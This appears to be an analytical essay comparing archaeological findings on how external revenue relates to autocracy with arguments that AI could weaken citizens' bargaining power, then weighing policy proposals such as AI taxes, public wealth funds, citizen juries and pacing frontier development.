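The autocracy index runs from 0 (power widely shared) to 6 (autocratic). According to ASU News' *Deep history of democracy* (2026), Teotihuacan, a city of about 80,000 people, scored as more collective and the Maya city of Tikal as more autocratic.

The table codes both cities on seven of the index's 27 questions. These codes are illustrative, not the team's own, and mostly follow Feinman's descriptions in Scientific American's *What archaeology reveals about the rise of all-powerful rulers*.

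| Group | Question | Tikal | Teotihuacan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of decisions | Palace (1), administrative building (0.5) or council hall (0)? | 1 | 0.5 |
| Decision-makers | Monuments to particular rulers? | 1 | 0 |
| Checks on rulers | Small, exclusive public buildings? | 1 | 0 |
| Public messages | Art about the ruling dynasty? | 1 | 0 |
| Access | No large places to assemble? | 1 | 0 |
| Information | Writing about the dynasty? | 1 | No data |
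| Information | One place for decisions (1), several ranked ones (0.5) or several equal ones (0)? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tops of Tikal's temples had room for one to three people, while at least ten could meet on top of Teotihuacan's pyramids. Maya artists often showed a king stepping on a captive. Teotihuacan's murals show unnamed people in procession and important figures handing out water and seeds. Archaeologists have tunnelled under Teotihuacan's three largest pyramids looking for a royal tomb. They found offerings and some sacrificial victims, but no king's burial.

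Tikal scores 1 in each of the first five groups. Its two answers on information average 0.75, so its total across the six groups is 5.75. Teotihuacan scores 0.5 for the place of decisions and 0.5 for information, for a total of 1. Because it left no written records, its information score comes from a single question. Using all 27 questions would probably bring the two cities closer together. The sacrificial victims also show that a low score doesn't mean a gentle government.

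### Where the money came from

Feinman's team scored revenue separately. The external revenue score is the average of the answers to four yes-or-no questions: whether there were royal estates, whether there was a slave economy or other forced labour, whether the ruler controlled mines, and whether the ruler controlled long-distance trade routes. Three more questions cover internal revenue, such as taxes on labour and harvests.

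Feinman thinks Maya lords depended heavily on trade in jade, cacao, obsidian and feathers along the Usumacinta River. Teotihuacan's government probably relied mainly on labour taxes, perhaps with some tax on farmers and craftworkers. If so, a Maya kingdom with a trade route but no other external revenue would score 0.25, and Teotihuacan would score 0.

Across the 40 cases, the external score correlates with the autocracy index at about 0.73 (p < 0.000001), so external revenue statistically accounts for about 54% of the variation in autocracy. Population size accounts for only 11%. (Feinman says "around a quarter" in the interview, speaking loosely of this study and an earlier one on inequality together.) The number of levels in the political hierarchy accounts for 17%, and the time since farming began for about 5%, which is not significant. Large societies could therefore be quite inclusive,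 and small ones quite autocratic.

Spectacular rituals centred on the ruler correlate with autocracy slightly more strongly than finance does, accounting for 59% of the variation, although Feinman calls finance the strongest factor shaping rulers' power. The researchers treat such rituals as an effect of how a society was governed and revenue as a possible cause. That is sensible, but the correlations alone can't establish that.

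This link is much better supported than Peregrine's for the cold of 536. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.55 to 0.85. The cases are not all independent, since seven are Rome at different dates, but a correlation this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with only 31 cases.

Bias is a more serious concern than chance. The same specialists coded each place's government and revenue, using questions they had designed with the theory in mind and revised after trying them out. An archaeologist who believes that a king dominated a city may be more likely to conclude that he also controlled its trade. Blanton and Fargher scored 30 states mostly from written sources, which provides a partial check. The link between revenue and control over the ruler was weaker in those states.

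The external score also counts how many of four kinds of external revenue a state had, not how much it collected from each. A kingdom that got nine-tenths of its income from one silver mine would score 0.25, while a kingdom that got a little income from all four sources would score 1. We therefore can't use the study to determine how much external revenue a government can have before it becomes dangerous.

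### Rulers who went looking for revenue

Feinman and his colleagues attribute the link to bargaining power, as Blanton and Fargher did. Feinman adds that farmers in the ancient world could often move away, so a ruler who lived on their taxes had to make them want to stay. He thinks rulers with external revenue mostly ignored their free subjects instead of terrorising them, because the rulers had little to gain from them either way.

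But autocrats may also seek out external revenue. Feinman describes how a ruler could turn small farmers, who pay taxes and can leave, into estate workers, who can't leave, by seizing control of their labour. The archaeologists count a slave estate as external revenue even though its owner depends completely on the people who work there. Being useful to a ruler therefore isn't enough to give people power if they can't refuse to work.

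In Roman history, plunder and the weakening of political institutions probably each contributed to the other. Julius Caesar's conquest of Gaul made him rich and helped him challenge the Republic's institutions, so plunder came before one-man rule. But he could use the plunder that way only because the Republic had already lost much of its control over its generals.

Human Bridges' *Vicious Cycles* (2026) describes autocracy, inequality and external revenue as reinforcing one another, but cautions that economics doesn't "mechanically" determine politics. An earlier Human Bridges article, *Scale Raises the Ceiling* (2026), calls democracy "fundamentally" a fiscal arrangement. That claim is too strong for a correlation that leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

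To find out which came first, archaeologists would need to date changes in both revenue and government at the same places. Feinman's team scored only four places at more than one date, which is too few. Monte Albán would be a good place to try. It had collective government for more than a thousand years before statues glorifying rulers appeared, along with signs that rulers inherited their position. If its leaders had taken over a trade route a century before those changes, the bargaining explanation would look much stronger.

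### If rulers need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they can't run without people. They expect this dependence to weaken in steps, none of which requires an AI system to rebel or a politician to plan a coup. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so can undercut them. Wages then make up a smaller part of the economy, so people have less influence as workers and as customers. The state gets more of its money from AI profits, so it has less reason to make sure citizens are represented. AI also gives the state new ways to influence what people believe and do, which makes it harder for them to organise.

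Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with labour's share of American output, which has been about 60% for more than a century. They also say that even murderous regimes of the past depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. But collapse can take a long time. The Mamluks ruled Egypt for 170 years after the plague while its irrigation decayed.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They say that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason, and AI surveillance and armed drones could weaken the second. Their historical evidence is mainly about modern oil states. They also cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed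 most societies towards rigid hierarchies, and that after industrialization, societies with educated and fairly free citizens did better.

*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why elites gave ordinary people the vote, uses history in the most detail. War was one reason, because governments could raise mass armies more easily if they offered political rights in return. Most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. Wars also required taxes, and people could demand a say in return for paying them. Industry was another reason, because employers came to depend on educated workers. Economic growth also often narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from poor voters.

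Von Knebel is more doubtful that elites shared power because they feared armed citizens, since countries with more privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. He also admits that modern democracy is so recent that researchers have few cases and many possible explanations for each.

Mass armies don't always lead to shared power. Under Stalin, the Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history, and its soldiers had no safe way to refuse. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them to fight. So a government's need for its people is neither sufficient for inclusive governance nor always necessary. But it probably makes inclusive governance more likely, so losing that need would be worrying.

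In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which elites no longer need workers, and suggests that the closest parallel is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Carvalho also mentions the samurai, whose skill with the sword counted for little against conscripted peasants with rifles. Rifles took power from a small warrior class and made ordinary recruits more valuable. Fully automated weapons could make both recruits and trained soldiers unnecessary.

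These arguments are about AI more advanced than what exists in late 2026, when most people still have jobs. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Progress might also be uneven. A government could get most of its revenue from AI profits while still needing human soldiers, nurses and electricians, any of whom could go on strike.

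### Oil money and democracy

Political scientists call a government a rentier state if it gets most of its income from a resource, usually oil, instead of from taxing its people. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the idea in 1970. The idea is close to what archaeologists call external revenue, and it gives writers on AI a modern comparison with much better records than ancient states have.

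States with similar revenue can treat their populations very differently. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and in each country one autocrat then ruled for decades. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

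Eibl and Hertog think that oil-rich rulers provide for their people when they fear a revolt. If so, people in Oman had some bargaining power even though the state hardly needed their taxes. Drago and Laine reply that a government with good enough AI surveillance would have less to fear. Oman still shows that a ruler with external revenue won't necessarily let people starve. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, is wrong to list Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

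But Oman's sultan shared his wealth much more widely than his power, so his example would only partly reassure people who worry about losing their influence to AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism* argues that public jobs and benefits in oil-rich countries can make citizens more dependent on the government, while the government stays protected from financial pressure from private business.

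Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined records going back to 1800 and found that resource wealth did not generally make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect on democracy depends more on who controls the resource than on how much of it a country has.

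The Carnegie Endowment (2008) noted that Kuwait's politics didn't fit the theory's prediction that its growing dependence on oil would push it deeper into autocracy. At the time, Kuwait had an elected parliament that regularly challenged ministers. The emir suspended that parliament in 2024, so Kuwait is now weaker evidence against the theory.

Norway is a better counterexample. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, yet it is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had been a stable democracy with capable, fairly honest officials for decades before it found oil, and it put much of the oil money into a public fund. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

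This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway's oil didn't replace its workers. The state still needed nurses, teachers, soldiers and taxpayers, so they kept their bargaining power while the oil money came in. AI could provide revenue and also remove much of the need for workers, a combination no oil state has faced.

### A hypothetical state that loses a third of its wage taxes

Suppose a state collects 100 in revenue, with 60 from taxes on wages and 40 from sales, property and ordinary companies. AI then replaces many workers, and total wages fall by a third. If wage tax revenue falls in proportion, it drops to 40. Four AI companies make up the missing 20 by paying 5 each, and everything else stays the same.

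The state wouldn't get those 20 automatically. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes that taxes on a worker come to about a third of labour cost, while the profit from an AI system doing the same job bears far less tax. In the example, wages would have fallen from 180 to 120. If the lost 60 became company profits and the state taxed profits at 15%, it would collect only 9. To collect 20, it would have to tax those profits at a third or wait for them to more than double.

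Going by the archaeologists' questions, the 20 would count as internal revenue, because it is a tax on local production. But they explain that internal revenue leads to shared power because the ruler needs the cooperation of many taxpayers, and here there are four. If one company threatened to leave, the state could lose 5, equal to an eighth of its wage taxes. In a country with 16 million equally paid workers, two million would have to stop paying to match that threat, and two million people are much harder to organise than one board of directors. The government would still have to bargain, but increasingly with the owners of AI companies. That is closer to oligarchy, or rule by a small wealthy group, than to the one-man rule of a king with a silver mine.

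The answer changes if the companies can't refuse. If the state owned the AI systems, the income would be external in the same sense as income from a royal mine. A state that could jail the owners at will would be in much the same position. When the Russian oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky challenged Vladimir Putin, he went to prison, and most other business owners stayed passive. Although his company paid taxes like any other, he had very little power to bargain.

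A country without AI companies could instead face a shortfall in tax revenue. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models automation in the 27 European Union countries. In its main scenario, automating public services saves money, but the loss of tax revenue outweighs the savings in the EU as a whole and in all but two member states. If foreign investors own the new machines, the income that goes abroad escapes taxes on consumption and may escape taxes on capital too. The model assumes that everyone stays employed, so it probably understates the shortfall.

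A state in that position has no rich new source of money, so it still depends on its people's taxes, but they have less to give. The fear that AI will make governments independent of their citizens therefore applies mainly to countries that can tax or own large AI companies, such as the United States and China. Elsewhere, the more immediate danger is that the government will be too poor to do its job.

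Even in the hypothetical state, AI companies supply only a fifth of the revenue, a smaller share than Norway gets from oil. Wage earners pay twice as much, and ordinary people also pay most of the sales taxes. AI companies would replace most wage taxes only if the change were far larger. If wages fell by nine-tenths, wage taxes would bring in only 6 of the original 60, and AI companies would have to supply the other 54.

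Drago and Laine suggest watching for this kind of shift. Company taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, and they say the curse will be taking hold when revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This share is easy to measure, but it can't distinguish a democracy such as Norway, which taxes a rich industry, from an autocracy that depends on one.

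### Votes without bargaining power

Even if nobody needs their work, voters with secure rights can tax AI companies. Retired people, for example, do little paid work and don't serve in the army, but democratic governments are very reluctant to cut their pensions because retirees vote.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the vote is only as secure as the institutions that enforce it, which also consist of people. Election officials count the ballots, judges rule on disputes, and police officers and soldiers can refuse to help a leader who has lost. Feinman makes a similar point about imperial China, where officials who had passed examinations and felt loyal to their home towns often checked the emperor. In the 31 ancient cases with enough evidence, choosing officials on merit correlated with inclusive governance about as strongly as external revenue correlated with autocracy. A leader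 who replaced most officials with obedient AI systems would remove a check that doesn't depend on revenue.

Taxing AI companies could also be difficult if their income moves easily. Drago and Laine argue that a state that taxes AI heavily to support its people could fall behind its rivals. But von Knebel cites research suggesting that elites tolerate democracy more readily when they can move their wealth out of reach of high taxes. If AI profits can easily go abroad, their owners have less reason to fear voters, but voters will get less from them. Voters can tax the profits more heavily if they depend on huge data centres that nobody can move, but the owners then have a stronger reason to resist democracy, as landowners and oil-rich rulers often have done.

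The order of events may therefore matter. Norway's voters had secure rights before the oil money arrived, and its politicians had to decide in public what to do with it. Today's democracies are in a similar position with AI, since most of their revenue still comes from people who can vote, strike and complain. They would probably find it much easier to decide how to tax and control AI companies now than after those companies become their main source of revenue.

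## Proposals for making societies resilient to AI, judged against the record

Researchers, companies and politicians have proposed many ways to prepare societies for AI. Kemp and Peregrine base their advice on past collapses and disasters, and OpenAI cites the American reforms of the Progressive Era. Most of the other proposals resemble something a past society tried, so the historical record is a rough test of them.

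Kapoor and colleagues make the general case for resilience. They sort responses to AI by whether people take seriously its potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and professional habit. They think many heads of AI companies see only the potential, while people who see only the obstacles tend to defend existing institutions against any change. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They expect highly capable AI to stay widely available, so they want many defences besides making the systems themselves safe. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences.

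The Hohokam canals and the slow reforms of industrial Britain both fit this view, since institutions mattered in each case and were hard to change. But neither case helps much in choosing which defences to build first.

### Measuring how ready a country is

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure readiness before a shock, using three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as poverty or a weak state. Coping capacity covers whatever helps in the immediate aftermath, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, such as training more security specialists. The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, all of which AI could make easier, but not yet job losses.

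Like archaeologists, they rely on proxies. They use the number of people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals, and tax revenue as a share of the economy as one sign of state capacity. The tax measure would miss a change in who funds the state, because the share could stay the same while a few AI companies replaced millions of workers as the main taxpayers.

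When Gandhi and his colleagues tried the framework on Australia, they found that the country could improve its medical stockpiles and its screening of purchases that could help someone make a weapon. They gave no overall score because they had no standard for how much resilience is enough. They found the Global Health Security Index useful for biological risks, but it was one of the preparedness indices that failed to predict infections in the 177-country study of COVID-19. Trust between people did predict infections, so it may deserve more weight than official plans.

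They also say that their choice of indicators is only illustrative and that nobody knows how to weight them. Archaeology gives some reason to include state capacity and participation in government, but Australia can't use a correlation among 20 ancient societies to decide how many points each should get.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* applies the same three groups to companies that offer AI agents. A company adds to vulnerability when power stations or hospitals come to depend on its agents. It adds to coping capacity when it gives customers tools to notice and stop a failing agent, and to adaptive capacity when it publishes failures so that others can avoid them. The researchers tried this on Microsoft's public documents. These show what Microsoft promises, but they are poor evidence of what its customers do, just as a king's monuments are poor evidence of how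 he governed.

The same paper warns that talk of resilience can shift responsibility onto the people who have to cope. This happened in Groningen, where leases made tenants responsible for dikes they couldn't afford to repair. A hospital can train its nurses to catch an AI system's mistakes, but only the company that built the system can correct them.

### A say for ordinary people

Kemp wants citizens to share in decisions about AI that private companies now make alone. Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* reports that, in an April 2026 talk to students, he suggested juries of ordinary people, briefed by experts. The article also mentions ancient Athens, where assigning civic duties by lottery limited the elite's power.

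Peregrine's advice is more local. He wants officials to personally invite residents to planning meetings instead of just letting them attend. He also recommends that emergency workers get to know their counterparts in other agencies, and that governments fund community groups, perhaps with small rewards for volunteers.

The historical support for both comes mainly from Peregrine's own studies, which are suggestive but small. It fits his advice better than Kemp's. Members of a village council knew the local fields and could act on their decisions. Most members of a jury on AI would know little about the technology at first, and a company could ignore their verdict unless the law made it binding. Athenians chosen by lot held real offices, so a jury with the power to delay an AI release would be closer to the ancient examples than one that only gives advice. Modern trials can directly test whether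 randomly chosen people can judge technical questions well, and archaeology adds nothing to those trials.

Broad consultation also takes time. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take several years to act, while AI may change completely in that time. If a jury needs six months to recruit its members, hear experts and report, companies may already have replaced the model it was asked about. One remedy is a standing jury, similar to Athens's council of 500, whose members served for a year. Such a jury could decide quickly whether to delay a release, but it would be a poor substitute for a long public debate about what people should live on if AI does most of the work.

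### Sharing the gains and the losses

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), first published in April, is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Its proposals include taxes on automated labour, trials of a 32-hour working week, and safety nets that start automatically (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI describes the ideas as early and exploratory. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that the company is again presenting itself as a responsible steward while preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to read the proposals closely, but it isn't evidence that they would fail.

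*OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, by Gardels, quotes OpenAI citing the Progressive Era and the New Deal as evidence that democracies can respond to new technology. They did respond, but it took about three decades. Automatic safety nets are a sensible answer to this delay. If a law passed today raises benefits whenever unemployment goes above 6%, nobody has to win a vote in the middle of a crisis. The evidence for designing such a law should come from modern records of unemployment insurance, not from Bronze Age granaries.

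Archaeology also gives no general reason to reduce inequality for the sake of stability. The better historical argument for redistribution is that the poor suffer most in a shock.

Groningen's neglected dikes provide a stronger case for making AI companies share the losses they cause. One way is to let people sue them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that obeying new AI laws should not protect a company from liability for harm, and that liability isn't enough by itself. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is otherwise very critical of Amodei's company.

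Liability isn't enough, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. For example, a company worth $100 billion might earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a system early, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society would be better off if the company waited. But the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so an early release still pays. The landlords of Groningen had more reason to prevent harm, because they owned land that the sea could take.

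### A fund that pays every citizen

The most discussed form of redistribution is a public fund that owns part of the AI industry and pays everyone a share of its profits. OpenAI's paper proposes one. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would tax AI companies to pay for dividends, housing and other public needs. President Trump has also shown interest in giving Americans a stake, though Stan reported in June that no legal mechanism for it existed (*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, 2026).

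The proposals differ greatly in size. Sanders wants a 50% stake in the companies. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...*, relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated 5%. According to Gardels, Altman has also suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year. If the fund kept all these shares, it would own about a fifth of each company after nine years and half after a little more than 27 years.

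Suppose a country has 10 million adults, in five equal groups with average incomes of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $100,000. The richest group owns all the AI companies, which pay it $100 billion a year, half of its income. The Gini coefficient for the five averages is 0.40. The fund acquires a fifth of the companies without paying the owners. It receives $20 billion a year and pays every adult $2,000 a year. The poorest group's income rises by 20%, the richest group's falls by 8% after counting the fund's payments to its members, and the Gini coefficient drops to 0.36.

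This is a real improvement, especially for the poorest, but $2,000 wouldn't replace a lost wage of $30,000. Even a fund that owned every AI company could pay each person only $10,000 unless profits grew.

The political effect is less encouraging. In collective action theory, people can influence their rulers because the state needs their money. Taxpayers can deprive a government of revenue by refusing to pay, but a million people who refused their dividends would save it $2 billion. A government could even stop paying people who protest, whereas a king who lived on his farmers' taxes lost income whenever he ruined them.

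The historical link between revenue and shared power is fairly strong, and Oman fits it, since its sultan shared oil wealth but little power. Norway and Alaska are more hopeful examples, and OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* names their funds as models to study. But both already had elections when the oil money arrived, and both still needed workers. Alaska's payments have also depended on politicians. In 2016 the governor cut that year's dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the decision. Alaskans could vote against the governor at the next election, but they couldn't put pressure on him by withholding revenue.

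The effect on power would depend partly on who holds the shares. If the state holds them, it receives the income directly and can vote as a shareholder. If each citizen holds shares in a personal account, the state has to tax people to get the income, and seizing ten million accounts would be harder than changing one line of a budget. Small shareholders are difficult to organise, so they would have less control over the companies than one would expect from their numbers.

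A fund would also give voters a reason to oppose safety rules. If a rule reduced AI profits by a tenth, each adult in the example would lose $200 a year. A government that owned part of the companies it regulated would have the same incentive, much like the landowners of Guelders who prioritized mills over dikes. But citizens would live with the consequences of a failure, which might make them more careful than investors abroad.

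A fund could do a lot to prevent poverty, but it wouldn't replace the influence people have as workers and taxpayers, so a country with one would do well to keep other taxes that many people pay.

### More capable governments

Many of these plans need a government that can tax powerful companies and understand what those companies are building. The evidence that capable states protect people is better than that for any other measure here, but nearly all of it comes from modern disasters. Archaeology mainly adds examples of rulers using a strong state for their own benefit, which modern dictatorships already show can happen.

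Blanton and his colleagues found that well-governed states collapsed more severely, perhaps because people had stopped organising things for themselves. The evidence is weak, but it gives some reason to support the community groups Peregrine recommends alongside a strong central agency. If a cyberattack shut down a national benefits system, a neighbourhood group that already knew who needed food could start helping the same day.

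### Spare capacity and small failures

The best historical example of spare capacity is the granaries of the early Qing, which fed people through floods and droughts. Officials let the granaries decline over the following century. Hospitals and power companies already know that backups are useful, but they might learn from the granaries that backups decay. A hospital's plan for working without AI could decay too if nobody rehearses it.

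Backups also help less when they share a weakness. Suppose a hospital uses two AI systems from different companies, and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are unrelated, both systems fail together on one day in 10,000. If half of each system's failures come from a shared fault, perhaps because both were trained on the same data, they fail together on about one day in 200.

People may be a better backup than a second AI system because they fail in different ways. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* argues that differences in knowledge and personality slow a human group down but also help it notice problems and change course. A large team of AI agents may lack those differences, in which case a company that replaces a whole department with agents would lose some of its ability to catch mistakes.

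The historical evidence that small failures prepare a society for large ones is weak, because the scoring probably produced much of the pattern that Riris and his colleagues found. Aviation is a far better guide, because investigators have spent decades studying accidents and near misses in detail. AI companies could report failures in a similar way.

In Groningen, a report that the dikes were precarious led to no reform before the next flood. Incident reports about AI will probably also achieve little unless somebody has both the duty and the money to act on them.

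### Slowing the shock itself

All these measures would be easier with more time. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for ways to slow development if necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined possible legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators with much the same access as employees. According to VandeHei and Allen in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and Amodei suggests letting the government block training or releases.

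Amodei rejects a complete pause. He thinks it is infeasible, would delay great benefits and could let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first.

The wait would slow development proportionally more if development were already fast. Suppose a company normally produces a new model every six months, and the wait adds its full length to each cycle. In ten years the company would produce 13 to 15 models instead of 20, which wouldn't help much if reform takes 30 years. But if AI did most of the research and cut the normal cycle to one month, the company would produce 30 to 40 models instead of 120. The wait would therefore be more useful for preventing runaway acceleration than for giving slow institutions the time they need.

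The climate cases offer no direct support for pacing. The research on taxation offers a little, because AI companies resemble taxpayers who will pay only if others do too. Audits and inside evaluators could assure each company that its rivals are also waiting. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days, which may indicate how far a company will go without a law. The comparison with taxpayers is limited because ancient taxpayers lived under one government, while an American law wouldn't bind a Chinese company.

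Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls it regulatory capture, in which large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that they can afford the fixed costs and small companies can't. Something like this happened in Flanders, where a cash tax for the dikes suited abbeys and rich townspeople but was hard on peasants. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the most powerful models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

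Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should set its own speed, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, says that few people trust the companies or the safety advocates who come from inside them. Mowshowitz objects that even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. All three objections are reasons for someone other than the companies to set the limits. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe.

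If the government has the power to block dangerous models, officials could also use it to punish a company that had refused them a favour. Blanton and Fargher counted the right to appeal against officials' decisions as a mark of good government, and an AI law could let companies and citizens challenge a decision in court. Urgent blocks could take effect at once and expire after, say, 30 days unless a judge renewed them. The Ming had officials whose job was to object to abuses, but the Wan-li emperor avoided them, so a court would need the power to overrule the government.
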